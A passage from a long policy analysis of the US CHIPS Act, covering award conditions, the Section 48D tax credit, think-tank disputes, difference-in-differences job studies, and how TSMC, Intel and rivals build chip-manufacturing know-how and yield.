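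Commerce also had to complete extra consultation and reporting before it could give any one project more than $3 billion. It did so once and later reduced that award to below $3 billion. The limit restrains TSMC less than it seems to. It applies to each project, so a company that builds three fabs can receive three awards, and it evidently excludes loans, because TSMC's second Arizona project has $6.4 billion in grants and loans combined. It also limits how much Commerce can grant to a challenger for a single fab.

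Officials also spread the money along the supply chain. Eight of the 40 projects include packaging or testing, and five make materials or equipment, including the first American factory for a type of vacuum pump that every fab needs. Any foundry in the United States, whether TSMC's or a rival's, can benefit from these suppliers. But spreading the money this way meant that no single would-be competitor got a decisive sum.

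### What the companies had to agree to

A company that wins a grant pays the bills first, and the Commerce Department reimburses it after checking that it has reached an agreed milestone, such as finishing a building, getting the machines to work or producing a minimum quantity of chips. The 40 projects have 161 milestones, the last of which is in October 2033. By July 2025, companies had reported reaching 24 milestones, and Commerce had paid out $6 billion. Commerce can demand money back from a company that misses certain targets.

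Reimbursement protects taxpayers but is easiest for companies with plenty of cash. TSMC can pay for a fab out of its earnings while it waits to be reimbursed, whereas a weaker company may have to borrow. The milestones GAO describes concern construction, equipment and output. None requires a company to win outside customers, so a company could receive its full award for a fab that makes only its own chips. Intel no longer has to meet its milestones, because in August 2025 the government exchanged Intel's award for a stake in the company.

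The profit-sharing agreements are unlikely to cost companies much. The median threshold for sharing is $7.7 billion in profit, and the government's median share of profit above the threshold is 22%. If a project with those terms made $10 billion in profit, the company would owe 22% of the $2.3 billion above the threshold, or about $500 million. Commerce doesn't generally expect to collect, because it set the thresholds well above forecast profits. The agreements also don't limit what TSMC can charge for a wafer.

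For ten years after a CHIPS Act award, a company may not materially expand chip manufacturing in China or a few other countries, including Russia. Commerce's 2023 rules set the limit at a 5% increase in a plant's capacity, or 10% for older kinds of chip, and a company that exceeds it may have to return the whole award. The tax credit comes with a similar ten-year restriction. TSMC and Samsung both have fabs in China, so the limits affect the leader as well as a rival. But the limits apply only to expansion, so companies can keep running existing plants and selling chips there. Pollard and Brown (2026) point out in *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* that Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China and has packaging plants there.

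### The tax credit

The Section 48D tax credit repays part of what a company spends on a factory that makes chips or chipmaking equipment. It covers property that is integral to running the factory, according to Leddy in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*. Officials do not compare companies' plans, and the law sets no upper limit on what a company can claim. A company that owes too little tax to use the credit can take the money as a payment, so a rival that is losing money can benefit too.

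A factory qualifies for the tax credit only if construction begins by 31 December 2026. The rate is 25% for property that goes into use by the end of 2025 and 35% for property that goes into use later. A fab that a company starts building in December 2026 and opens in 2030 would therefore receive the 35% rate.

Suppose TSMC makes $100 billion of qualifying investment in Arizona, well below what it has announced. At 35% the credit is worth $35 billion, more than five times its $6.6 billion grant and close to the whole $39 billion that Congress provided for factory awards. Samsung planned to invest $37 billion in Texas. If all of that qualified at the same rate, the two companies would compare like this:

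| | TSMC (illustration) | Samsung (Texas plan) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying investment | $100 billion | $37 billion |
| Tax credit at 35% | $35.0 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Grants | $6.6 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Total | $41.6 billion | $17.7 billion |
| Total as a share of investment | 42% | 48% |

In practice, some spending, such as the cost of land, doesn't qualify for the credit. TSMC gets 1.4 times as much as Samsung in grants alone, and 2.3 times as much in this example when the credit is included. Samsung still receives more for each dollar it invests.

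TSMC and its rivals get the same percentage credit, so it doesn't make TSMC's American wafers cheaper relative to a rival's. The credit affects competition through production volume. Based on Goldberg and colleagues' estimates, TSMC's cost advantage would grow slightly if the credit led it to make more wafers in total, but not if it only moved production from Taiwan. The credit could also favour Intel, because American fabs probably make up a larger part of Intel's total investment than of TSMC's, and TSMC gets nothing from the credit for the fabs it is building in Taiwan.

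Some of the money cannot have caused any new investment. When Congress raised the tax credit rate in 2025, companies were already building fabs, and those opening from 2026 qualified for the higher rate. On $100 billion of investment, the extra ten percentage points are worth $10 billion, more than TSMC's whole grant. The increase may have kept a company from slowing down or abandoning a project, but it came too late to influence the decision to start.

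It has also made the credit far more expensive than Congress expected. House Ways and Means Republicans' *CHIPS Subsidy Plan Fails to Address Broader Challenge of Competition with China* (2022) put the credit's cost at $24 billion. At a 35% rate, about $69 billion of qualifying investment would cost that much. 박 (2026) reported in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* that companies have announced more than $825 billion of chip projects in the United States since the Act. If a tenth of that qualified at the full rate, the credit would cost about $29 billion.

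As of late November 2026, Congress had not extended the deadline for the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit. In August the leaders of the Senate Finance Committee, Republican Mike Crapo and Democrat Ron Wyden, committed to an extension (*Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*). On 19 November Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to extend the deadline by five years, which went to the same committee. Samsung's main American sites are in Texas and TSMC's are in Arizona. The extension could be added to a year-end package. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on 3 December that Senate leaders were trying to combine a stopgap spending bill with defence policy and other measures.

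Extending the credit would bring TSMC more money, but letting it lapse could hurt a newcomer more than TSMC. If TSMC started a $20 billion fab in December 2026 and a rival started an identical one in 2028, after the credit lapsed, TSMC would pay $13 billion after the credit. The rival would pay the full $20 billion, or 54% more, in addition to any disadvantage from having less experience. TSMC had broken ground on its fifth Phoenix fab by 4 December, less than four weeks before the deadline.

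Several proposals would also widen the credit. SEMI (2026), the trade association for chipmakers' suppliers and other semiconductor companies, wants it to cover materials and chip design. ITIF's *Extend the Semiconductor Sector Investment Credit* (2024) also proposed covering design. Cheaper materials would help any American fab. A design credit would go to companies such as Nvidia, which might then order more chips, but most likely from the foundry they already use.

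### The dispute over the aid

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *The CHIPS ACT Is Not a Subsidy Program* that the money is not a subsidy because it only offsets the higher cost of building in the United States and leaves the companies no richer. ITIF argues that few rational companies would build a fab in the United States without help. It says a fab costs 30% less to build in Asia and about 50% less in China, and that total federal support for companies such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC amounts to 30% to 35% of their investment.

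When the tax credit was 25%, ITIF calculated that federal aid would lower the cost of a $10 billion American fab to between $6.5 billion and $7 billion. The same fab would cost $7 billion in Asia generally and $5 billion in China, so the aid would close the gap with most of Asia but not with China. The credit is now 35%. Together with a typical grant of 5% to 15%, it covers 40% to 50% of the cost, which lowers the price of the American fab to between $5 billion and $6 billion. Unless the gap is wider than ITIF estimated, chipmakers now get more than they need to cover the difference in construction costs with most of Asia. They may need the extra for higher running costs, which the comparison leaves out.

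Even if ITIF's argument for the aid is right, it doesn't show that the aid will produce a second supplier. ITIF itself wrote that the Act would not fix any particular company's competitive problems. If the money only cancels the extra cost of building in America, it does so for both TSMC and Intel, and Intel's disadvantage against TSMC stays the same. ITIF nevertheless wants Intel to survive because the company is important to American know-how and national defence, and noted in 2024 that Intel had not yet received any of its grant.

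Pollard and Brown of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, object that nobody can control what a company does with the money. The Act bans recipients from spending CHIPS grants on buying back their own shares, but a grant frees up other money that the company can spend on buybacks. GlobalFoundries, which has up to $1.5 billion in CHIPS funding, announced $500 million in share buybacks in 2026. Pollard and Brown also quote the argument that officials can't tell which projects deserve investment because they have no profits and losses to guide them. Their figure of $280 billion for the cost of the Act covers all of its programmes and authorisations, and is about seven times the sum for factories.

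The buybacks suggest that GlobalFoundries could have found more of the money itself, but they don't show whether it would have built the same factories without a grant. The company had done some of the work, having reached its first two milestones in 2025. It reportedly waited for the Act before building, which suggests that the money influenced its decision. A ban on buybacks would make the programme look better, but it wouldn't show whether the factories depended on the grant.

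The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes both the grants and the credit. Michel (2024), in *Tax Cuts are Better than Central Planning*, favoured tax rules that treat all industries alike. The institute's *Charting Some Industrial Policy's Opportunity Costs* proposes "full expensing", which lets every company deduct the whole cost of an investment from its taxable profit at once. For a chipmaker this is worth much less than the credit. At the 21% corporate tax rate, deducting $100 billion saves $21 billion in tax, but the company would have saved most of that over the following years anyway, so the main gain is getting the money sooner. A company that makes no profit has nothing to deduct from, so a struggling rival would gain less than TSMC. This is a drawback if the aim is a second supplier, but not if the aim is the best use of capital across the economy.

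Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, called Section 48D a subsidy for data centres and urged Congress to let it expire on schedule. The credit applies to chip factories, and in October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend it to data centres (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended*, 2025). Data-centre owners benefit indirectly if the credit leads to cheaper or more plentiful chips. How much they benefit depends on competition between foundries, because strong rivals force a foundry to pass on some savings it could otherwise keep as profit.

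The aid may also become permanent. When the Senate passed the Act, Hodge (2022) predicted in *Chips Are Down in Semiconductor Tax World* that chipmaking would join wool, mohair and other industries that receive support "forever". The higher rate and the campaign for an extension fit that prediction. They are also hard to reconcile with the learning-by-doing argument, because a credit with the same rate for every company includes no test of whether a company has caught up. A permanent credit has to be justified by the higher cost of building in the United States, or by the value of having factories in more than one place.

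### What has changed since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act, and then put the programme under a new office meant to negotiate better deals. As of July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or cut. Commerce Secretary Lutnick prefers awards of 4% or less of a project's value, which is much easier for the largest builders to satisfy. Samsung's grant is 12.8% of its planned investment in Texas. To get below 4% and keep its full grant, Samsung would have to raise that investment from $37 billion to about $119 billion, in a business where it is still looking for customers.

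In July 2025 Commerce had about $3.8 billion left for factory grants. Twelve companies with preliminary agreements, worth up to $1.6 billion in total, were still waiting for final awards in June 2026. They include Bosch, Microchip Technology and Wolfspeed. Wolfspeed's proposed $750 million is almost half the total. None of the twelve makes leading-edge logic chips. In January 2026 Commerce signed a non-binding letter of intent with USA Rare Earth, a minerals and magnet company, for $277 million in direct funding and a loan of up to $1.3 billion in return for shares.

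Further letters in July offered seven companies a total of $874 million. The largest offers are up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries to develop optical links that move data between processors, up to $245 million for Kepler to work on new memory for AI, and up to $140 million for Multibeam's equipment for stacking and connecting chips. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, welcomes this as a shift from copying Taiwan's foundries at taxpayers' expense to easing bottlenecks elsewhere. Because the money is for developing technology, it may come from the Act's research budget rather than from the money left for factories.

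Better memory and packaging would help customers of both TSMC and a rival. But none of the companies Cytera names makes leading-edge logic chips, so American support for a second foundry still depends on the 2024 awards and the tax credit.

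## What statistical studies of jobs show about the CHIPS Act

Award records show how much money Commerce promised each company, but not what the companies did differently because of it. Job figures give an early indication of that. American employers report their staff numbers to state unemployment insurance systems, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes quarterly totals by county and industry long before researchers can get data on individual factories. Two studies use these totals to estimate how many jobs the Act, or the factories it subsidises, created. The results also give some idea of whether chipmakers responded to the subsidies and which of them grew.

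### How the studies estimate what would have happened anyway

Chip employment might have risen after 2021 without any subsidy, because the whole economy was recovering from the pandemic. A method called difference-in-differences compares the change in places that a policy affected with the change in similar places that it didn't:

effect = (change in affected counties) − (change in comparison counties)

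Suppose a county with a fab goes from 1,500 chip workers to 1,700, while a comparison county goes from 1,000 to 1,050. The method estimates that the policy created 200 − 50 = 150 jobs. The counties can start at different sizes, but the estimate is right only if both would have gained the same number of jobs without the policy. If the first county would have gained 100 more jobs than the second anyway, the policy created only 50.

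Often no single place is a good match. Researchers can then compare the affected place with a weighted average of several others, called a synthetic control. They choose the weights so that the average closely follows the affected place's history before the policy. Both studies combine the two methods by choosing weights that make the past trends run parallel and then comparing the changes. This approach still can't rule out that something else hit only the affected places at the same time as the policy.

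### Hiring that began before the law

*Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) makes two comparisons using data from 2015 to early 2025. The first compares 149 counties that already had chip facilities to 752 counties that had other high-tech employers but no chip facilities. The second compares 83 counties that had a fab to 66 counties that had chip facilities but no fab. The counties in the second comparison are more alike, but those without a fab may also have benefited from the Act's money for research and equipment makers, which would make the Act's effect on jobs look smaller than it was.

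| Comparison | Extra chip jobs per affected county | Increase | National total | 95% range for the national total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 chip counties with other high-tech counties | 110 | 12.7% | 16,390 | 6,200–26,700 |
| 83 fab counties with other chip counties | 180 | 11.8% | 14,940 | 6,400–23,500 |

The national totals are the county estimates multiplied by the number of affected counties, and the ranges are based on the study's standard errors. In 2021, the industry's trade association had forecast 42,000 new chip jobs.

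The estimate of indirect jobs, in construction, equipment and supplies, is less reliable. Erten and colleagues estimated 28,000 to 35,000 of these jobs nationally in a December 2025 draft, but 15,000 to 30,000 in the final version from June 2026. The draft apparently used larger estimates for the period after President Biden signed the Act, instead of their preferred estimates, which start in mid-2021, and in one comparison it added 57 jobs at suppliers where the estimate was a loss of 57. The evidence is strongest for construction, with an estimated 136 to 203 extra jobs per affected county.

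In both comparisons, chip employment began to pull ahead in the third quarter of 2021, just after the Senate passed a forerunner of the Act on 8 June. It levelled off around when Biden signed the Act in August 2022. Commerce did not complete the first major awards until November 2024. Almost all the hiring that the study attributes to the Act therefore happened before it became law, and at least two years before companies had firm awards.

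Erten and colleagues argue that companies expected the money and acted early. GlobalFoundries' chief executive called on Congress in April 2021 to fund the bill. That July, the company announced that it would spend $1 billion and add about 1,000 workers at its existing New York site. SkyWater, a small foundry in Minnesota, told investors that November that it was confident the bill would pass, and added 100 jobs around the same time. Expanding an existing fab is much faster than building a new one. Stiglitz added that companies expecting awards had reason to hire early because skilled staff were scarce.

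Investors seem to have expected the money too. In the three days around the bill's filing in May 2021, shares in American chip companies gained 2.7% more than their usual relationship with the stock market would predict. But the sample includes firms such as Nvidia and AMD that don't own chip factories, so the gain is only a rough measure of what investors thought factory subsidies were worth.

If this reading is right, expected subsidies changed what chipmakers did, which is some evidence of additionality. But neither GlobalFoundries nor SkyWater makes leading-edge logic chips. The study also has no data on individual companies or their grants, so it can't distinguish an extra job at TSMC in Phoenix from one at Intel. It leaves out new fabs in counties that had no chip facilities before.

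### Doubts about the cause

Other economists doubted that the Act caused all of this hiring. When the researchers presented their work, Justin Wolfers pointed out that many economists would treat an effect that begins before the policy as a sign that the method had failed. In a comment published with the study, Gabriel Chodorow-Reich noted that the comparison counties had almost no chip workers, never more than 3,000 in total. Subtracting their change therefore makes little difference, and the estimate is little more than the average rise in counties with chip facilities. The data also lack figures for counties with only a few employers, which the Bureau withholds to protect the employers' confidentiality. Those counties had about a quarter of all American chip workers in May 2021. The researchers entered zeros for them, and leaving them out instead makes the estimated effects larger.

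Chodorow-Reich also compared national chip employment with employment in a weighted mix of other high-tech industries. Chip employment still grew unusually fast from May 2021, so the rise seems real. But the subsidies are not the only possible cause, because the global chip shortage also gave manufacturers good reason to hire.

Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already acute in late 2020, five or six months before the hiring began, and that chip employment in Canada had only just returned to its pre-pandemic level by mid-2022. The German data support their argument less well. After Chodorow-Reich removed jumps caused by changes in how German statisticians classify factories, employment in Germany rose and fell much as it did in the United States.

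He also suggests that both causes may have been necessary, because the shortage created a need for more capacity somewhere and the promise of subsidies brought it to the United States. In that case, the promise of subsidies increased hiring in the United States but not worldwide.

During the discussion, Erten described a narrower check that compared chip counties whose companies later won awards with those whose companies did not. The gain in jobs was smaller in this comparison, but still present. This comes closer to measuring the effect of the grants, but Commerce favoured applicants with customers and sound finances, and such companies might have hired more without the grants.

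Pinelopi Goldberg, who worked on the wafer-price study, objected that the jobs did not last. By February 2025, national chip employment had lost nearly all its gains since 2021. The fall coincided with layoffs at Intel. She suggested that some companies had hired to strengthen their bids for awards. Such hiring would be a response to the subsidy, but it might not add lasting capacity.

In other official data, John Haltiwanger saw that the rise in employment coincided with fewer closures and job cuts at existing plants. He wondered whether the Act was keeping businesses open that would otherwise have closed. Keeping a weak company in business can preserve a choice for buyers, but it does not give the company the yield or customers that a second supplier needs.

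### TSMC and Intel in one county

In *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Wu and Liu (2026) studied Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. TSMC broke ground there in April 2021, and Intel, a possible rival, started on two new fabs a few months later. For each of 11 industries, Wu and Liu compared Maricopa with a synthetic version built from up to 40 counties where that industry was of similar size. They left out neighbouring counties and any with more than $10 billion of new chip investment.

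Wu and Liu found no net gain in chip manufacturing jobs. From spring 2021 to the end of 2025, chip employment averaged 2% below the synthetic county's, and in 2025 it was 7% below, a gap of about 1,300 jobs. TSMC reported more than 3,000 employees in Arizona in early 2025, while Intel was cutting staff there as part of a company-wide restructuring. Wu and Liu attribute the lack of a net gain to the hiring and the cuts offsetting each other.

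This is consistent with subsidies helping the leader grow while its rival shrinks, but it is weak evidence for that. The county data do not identify companies, so the evidence that Intel's job cuts offset TSMC's hiring comes from the companies' own reports. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 43% below the synthetic county to 70% above it. Wu and Liu's figures imply that Maricopa started with about 19,500 chip workers, so TSMC's 3,000 would add about 15%. The method could easily have missed a gain of that size even if Intel had cut no jobs.

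The figures also don't show why Intel cut jobs. Chip employment in the comparison counties fell from mid-2024 too, which suggests that industry-wide conditions played a part. Wu and Liu say they cannot establish whether the new subsidised capacity contributed to those conditions. A smaller workforce also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller supply of chips, since one of Intel's new Arizona fabs began large-volume production in late 2025. Neither study has data on how many chips the fabs made, whose orders they filled or what buyers paid.

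The two studies seem to disagree about chip jobs because they measure different things. Wu and Liu compared Maricopa County with other counties that had at least 100 chip workers, nearly all of which Erten and colleagues would count as affected by the Act. If the Act raised chip employment everywhere, Wu and Liu's comparison would cancel out most of that rise. They estimate what the giant projects added beyond it.

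Maricopa did gain jobs in other industries. In the August 2026 version of *Where the CHIPS Fall*, the gain averaged about 16,800 jobs, of which 9,700 were in construction and 7,100 in the supply chain. More than 80% of the supply-chain jobs were in wholesale trade and technical services such as engineering, and few were in manufacturing. Of the estimates for the 11 industries, only the one for machinery wholesaling passes every statistical test in the paper, though the two for construction pass most. A revised version puts the average gain lower, at between 11,600 and 16,400 jobs.

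Arizona's imports of chemicals, metal products and machinery from Taiwan also rose compared with other states', which suggests that TSMC kept buying from its suppliers in Taiwan. Wu and Liu think specialised suppliers will move production only once local demand is enough to cover the cost. If TSMC's expansion creates that demand, Intel's fabs in the same county could buy from those suppliers too.

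### The cost per job

The August version put the cost at about $550,000 in grants per job, or close to $1 million with tax credits, compared with $22,000 to $125,000 per job in earlier studies of stimulus spending. The $550,000 figure is $14.5 billion in grants divided by the 26,500 extra jobs that Wu and Liu estimated for 2025, and it has two problems.

The $14.5 billion includes Intel's whole award of $7.9 billion, which also covers sites in New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that publishes the awards, lists $3.94 billion for Intel in Arizona. The figure also treats a job that lasts one year the same as a job that lasts five. The revised version counts job-years instead, where one job-year is one person employed for one year. Its estimate of $136,000 to $190,000 per job-year is close to what one gets by using only the Arizona grants and counting jobs over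 the 4.75 years of the study:

| Calculation | Grants | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August version | $14.5 billion | 26,500 jobs | $547,000 per job |
| The same with Arizona grants only | $10.54 billion | 26,500 jobs | $398,000 per job |
| Revised, higher job estimate | $10.54 billion | 16,400 × 4.75 job-years | $135,000 per job-year |
| Revised, lower job estimate | $10.54 billion | 11,600 × 4.75 job-years | $191,000 per job-year |

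The figure that includes tax credits is even rougher, because it applies the 35% rate to all the investment first announced for three fabs, although property that went into use before 2026 qualifies for only 25%.

Both versions compare the full promised grants with the jobs created in the projects' early years. By the end of 2025, the companies had made less than a quarter of the investment they had announced for the county, and only one of the three fabs covered by TSMC's grant was in production. The cost per job should fall as more fabs open, although the construction jobs will end when the fabs are built.

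Fabs create few jobs for the money companies invest in them. In the 2022 Economic Census, chipmakers' capital spending was $100,000 per employee, compared with $16,000 across all manufacturing. According to NIST, Intel expected to invest nearly $90 billion in four states and support about 10,000 manufacturing jobs, or roughly $9 million per job. Measured by jobs per dollar, a highly automated fab would look like poor value even if it gave Nvidia a real alternative to TSMC, and a fab would look better if it hired hundreds of extra engineers to fix its low yield.

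## Know-how and skilled workers that do not come with the equipment

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy their most advanced lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Much of their other equipment also comes from the same few suppliers. Yet Samsung and Intel have both had trouble with yield, the share of chips that work, on nodes where TSMC did well. Engineers also have to know how to run hundreds of machines together, and that knowledge is harder to buy than the equipment. A grant that helps pay for machines may therefore not be enough to create a second supplier.

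### How a fab raises its yield

A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over roughly three months. Each step has a recipe that sets the temperature, pressure, gas flows, electrical power and duration. The maker of an etching machine can supply a good recipe for that machine but not for the whole sequence, and a step that works by itself can spoil a layer that the fab adds a week later. As Intel's circuits shrank in the 1990s, its engineers found that air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water had begun to affect results. In one case, the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect.

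When too many chips fail, engineers look for the cause by comparing where inspection machines found defects on the wafer after important steps with where chips later failed electrical tests. A ring of failed chips near the edge may point to uneven etching, and a scratch in the same place on every wafer may point to a robot arm. The engineers then change one setting for half of a batch and see whether more chips work in that half.

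Engineers also have to adjust the machines that do the same step until they all give the same result. A large fab has many such machines, and two of the same model never behave in quite the same way. Without this matching, a chip's chance of working depends on which machines process it.

All this goes faster with large orders. Suppose a fab has ten etching chambers, and one of them lowers the yield of a large die from 45% to 44%. To tell that apart from chance, engineers need results for about 10,000 dies from that chamber. At 64 dies per wafer, that means about 155 wafers, or 1,550 across all ten chambers. A pilot line that makes 500 wafers a month needs three months to collect the data, while a fab that makes 20,000 needs a little over two days. Fixing the chamber raises the fab's overall yield by only a tenth of a percentage point, so engineers have to find a great many such faults. (Real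 failures come in clusters, which makes some faults easier to find than in this example and others harder.)

Customers with large orders therefore give a foundry information as well as money. TSMC's Phoenix site is supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). Most of Apple's chips are much smaller than AI processors, and a small chip can be profitable at a defect rate that would make a large one unprofitable. A foundry with such a customer can sell working chips while it reduces defects. A newcomer that starts with AI processors has to learn on chips that are harder to make profitably.

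### What low yield does to the cost of an AI chip

One can use the textbook yield formula, Y = e^(−A × D), to work out what defects cost. Assume that a wafer costs $20,000 and has room for 640 phone chips of 1 square centimetre or 64 AI dies of 8 square centimetres:

| Fatal defects per square centimetre | Phone chip: yield | Phone chip: cost per working die | AI die: yield | AI die: cost per working die |
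|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | $33 | 67% | $470 |
| 0.1 | 90% | $35 | 45% | $700 |
| 0.2 | 82% | $38 | 20% | $1,550 |
| 0.4 | 67% | $47 | 4% | $7,670 |

When the defect density doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per square centimeter, each working phone chip costs 11% more and each working AI die costs more than twice as much. A foundry with the higher density would have to sell its wafers for about $9,000 to match the price per working AI die of a leader that charges $20,000 per wafer. The actual increase is usually smaller, because designers include spare circuits and can sell a die with some of its faulty parts switched off.

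For a buyer, the lost output may matter more than the added cost. A Blackwell processor has two large dies, so the higher defect density would add about $1,700 to its cost. Nvidia could absorb that, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that the processor would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. But a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month would supply dies for only 129,000 processors a month instead of 288,000. A construction subsidy can pay for a fab big enough to make up for the poor yield, and buyers might accept that yield at least until AI chips are no longer scarce and they start comparing prices again.

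Packaging failures also raise costs by ruining parts that already work. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported in May that TSMC's yield for its CoWoS packaging is above 98%. If the dies and memory in one package cost $5,000, failures add about $100 to the cost of each good unit at a 98% yield and about $560 at a 90% yield.

### How Intel copied its own factories

In the 1980s Intel had about half a dozen plants that nominally ran the same technology but used different machines and recipes. Craig Barrett, who was in charge of manufacturing, recalled in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009) that moving a product from one plant to another was "next to impossible". Engineers at each plant liked to make their own improvements. Gasser (1998) concluded from Intel's 1-micron process, in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, that such uncontrolled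 changes can limit output when a company moves a process into production. With the 0.8-micron process that followed, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and yields took about a year to match across factories.

Barrett's solution, "Copy Exactly", was to make every factory the same. A new plant copies everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Engineers then compare the sites at four stages: the gases and energy that go into each machine, the result of each step, test structures that take several steps to build, and the finished chip. If something doesn't match, they have to find out why and may not compensate by adjusting something else. Anyone with a better idea has to introduce it at all the sites at once.

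Keeping factories nearly identical also makes mistakes easier to find. When Intel moved its 0.5-micron process to two new factories, a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring. Since almost everything else was identical, the engineers had only two possible causes to check, and within a week they traced the fault to a typing error in a recipe. Both factories matched the yield of the original development line. Intel's own engineers reported these results, and the comparison is between different generations of technology, but the improvement over the earlier year-long lag is large.

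Intel still develops each process in a central fab and transfers it "identically" to the others, according to Intel's *Manufacturing Capital*. I-Connect007 reported on one such transfer, of the EUV-based Intel 4 process to a factory in Ireland.

In an interview summarised in Chip History's *Craig Barrett*, Barrett said Intel's Copy Exactly method guaranteed a virtual second source that was better than any outside one. But the second factory belonged to the same company, so it gave customers no new supplier to bargain with. The same is true of TSMC's Arizona fabs.

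Copying a factory also requires a finished process that works well, and it doesn't help a company develop the next process. Intel was skilled at copying factories, but this could not make up for its 10nm process running years late in the 2010s.

### How TSMC brought its process to Arizona

TSMC modeled its Phoenix factory on one in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. From 2021 it sent about 600 newly hired American engineers to Tainan, typically for 12 to 18 months, and moved experienced staff from Taiwan to Phoenix. In April 2024 the news site Rest of World reported that about half of the 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan. Former American employees told the site that language had been an obstacle because so much of the discussion and paperwork was in Mandarin.

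The first labour shortage TSMC reported was of people to install the machines rather than run them. In July 2023 the company postponed mass production at its first Phoenix fab from 2024 to 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, it blamed an "insufficient amount of skilled workers" with experience installing equipment in a chip factory, and planned to bring specialists from Taiwan. The Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, which represented many of the workers on the site, objected, and a local pipefitters' union petitioned against about 500 visas. In a December 2023 agreement, TSMC committed to supporting a training programme and the council accepted that some specialists might come from abroad.

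Both sides had reasons to favour their own account, since TSMC was seeking a CHIPS Act award and had a delay to explain, and the unions had jobs to protect. But Micron also postponed the opening of its first New York fab, from 2028 to 2030, and the county government blamed shortages of labour and supplies. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who think a lack of experienced builders partly explains why fabs take longer to build in the United States than in Taiwan.

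A later dispute concerns TSMC's permanent staff. In August 2024 a TSMC recruiting executive sued the company in a federal court in California, and twelve other current and former employees joined the case that November. They allege that TSMC favoured Taiwanese and other East Asian people in hiring and promotion, and used Mandarin in ways that shut out everyone else. TSMC says it hires and promotes without regard to race or nationality. The lawsuit touches on how TSMC moved its know-how, because the company relied on experienced Taiwanese engineers who shared a language with each other and with colleagues in Tainan. A government that wants yields as high as Taiwan's will find it hard to insist on American staff as well during the first few years.

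Early yields at TSMC's Phoenix fab were good. Rick Cassidy, who led TSMC's American business, told a webinar in October 2024 that the yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, according to Bloomberg. Wei, the chief executive, told analysts in January 2025 only that it was comparable. Neither gave the yield or named the chip. If the Taiwanese figure was 80%, four extra points would lower the cost of a working die by about 5%. Phoenix was copying a process from a family that TSMC had run in volume in Taiwan since 2020, which is easier than starting a new node. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026. That would be difficult with a bad yield, although subsidies also help profits.

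### How know-how passes between companies

A rival cannot copy TSMC's fab in Tainan, but it may be able to license a process from another chipmaker. In 2014 GlobalFoundries gave up on its own 14nm process and licensed Samsung's, and by 2016 its New York fab was using it to make processors for AMD. Customers could in principle send the same design to either company, which is close to what buyers want from a second supplier. But in 2018 GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7nm process because of the cost, and it has not competed at the leading edge since. The licence had given it a working process in about two years, but did not provide the money or customers it needed to develop the next one.

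In joint development, engineers from two companies work together on an unfinished process, so both learn which ideas failed. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, is getting its 2nm technology from IBM this way. But IBM sold its chip factories in 2015, so it has no recent experience of keeping yields high over hundreds of thousands of wafers.

TSMC has little reason to offer a competitor either kind of deal. The government could make a licence a condition of a grant, but none of the award terms GAO describes requires one.

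Companies can also learn by visiting rivals' factories. In the mid-1980s Japanese chipmakers were beating Intel on cost and quality, and Barrett took planeloads of executives to tour their factories. After about two years, he recalled, they concluded that the Japanese "weren't doing anything very sophisticated or anything very secret", but were controlling their processes statistically and with more discipline. Intel then trained its whole staff in those methods, and by 1990 Japanese executives were visiting Intel to see how it worked. The change took about five years, even though Intel's rivals had let it tour their factories. Barrett was describing his own success, however, and Intel had meanwhile left the memory business, where Japanese competition was fiercest.

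A chipmaker can gain know-how faster by hiring a competitor's engineers. Liang Mong-song worked on several generations of TSMC's processes before he left in 2009. He joined Samsung in 2011, and in early 2015 Samsung began mass production of 14nm chips slightly ahead of TSMC's equivalent. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC started making 14nm chips in 2019 and 7nm chips by 2022, without EUV machines, which export controls prevent it from buying.

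Liang's career is limited evidence that one person can take a process from company to company, though people often cite it for this. Both Samsung and SMIC already had large engineering teams and a great deal of money, and nobody can know how they would have done without him. Samsung also fell behind TSMC again on later nodes. An experienced leader probably saves a company time by knowing which approaches don't work, but that helps only if the company has the people and wafers to pursue the ones that do.

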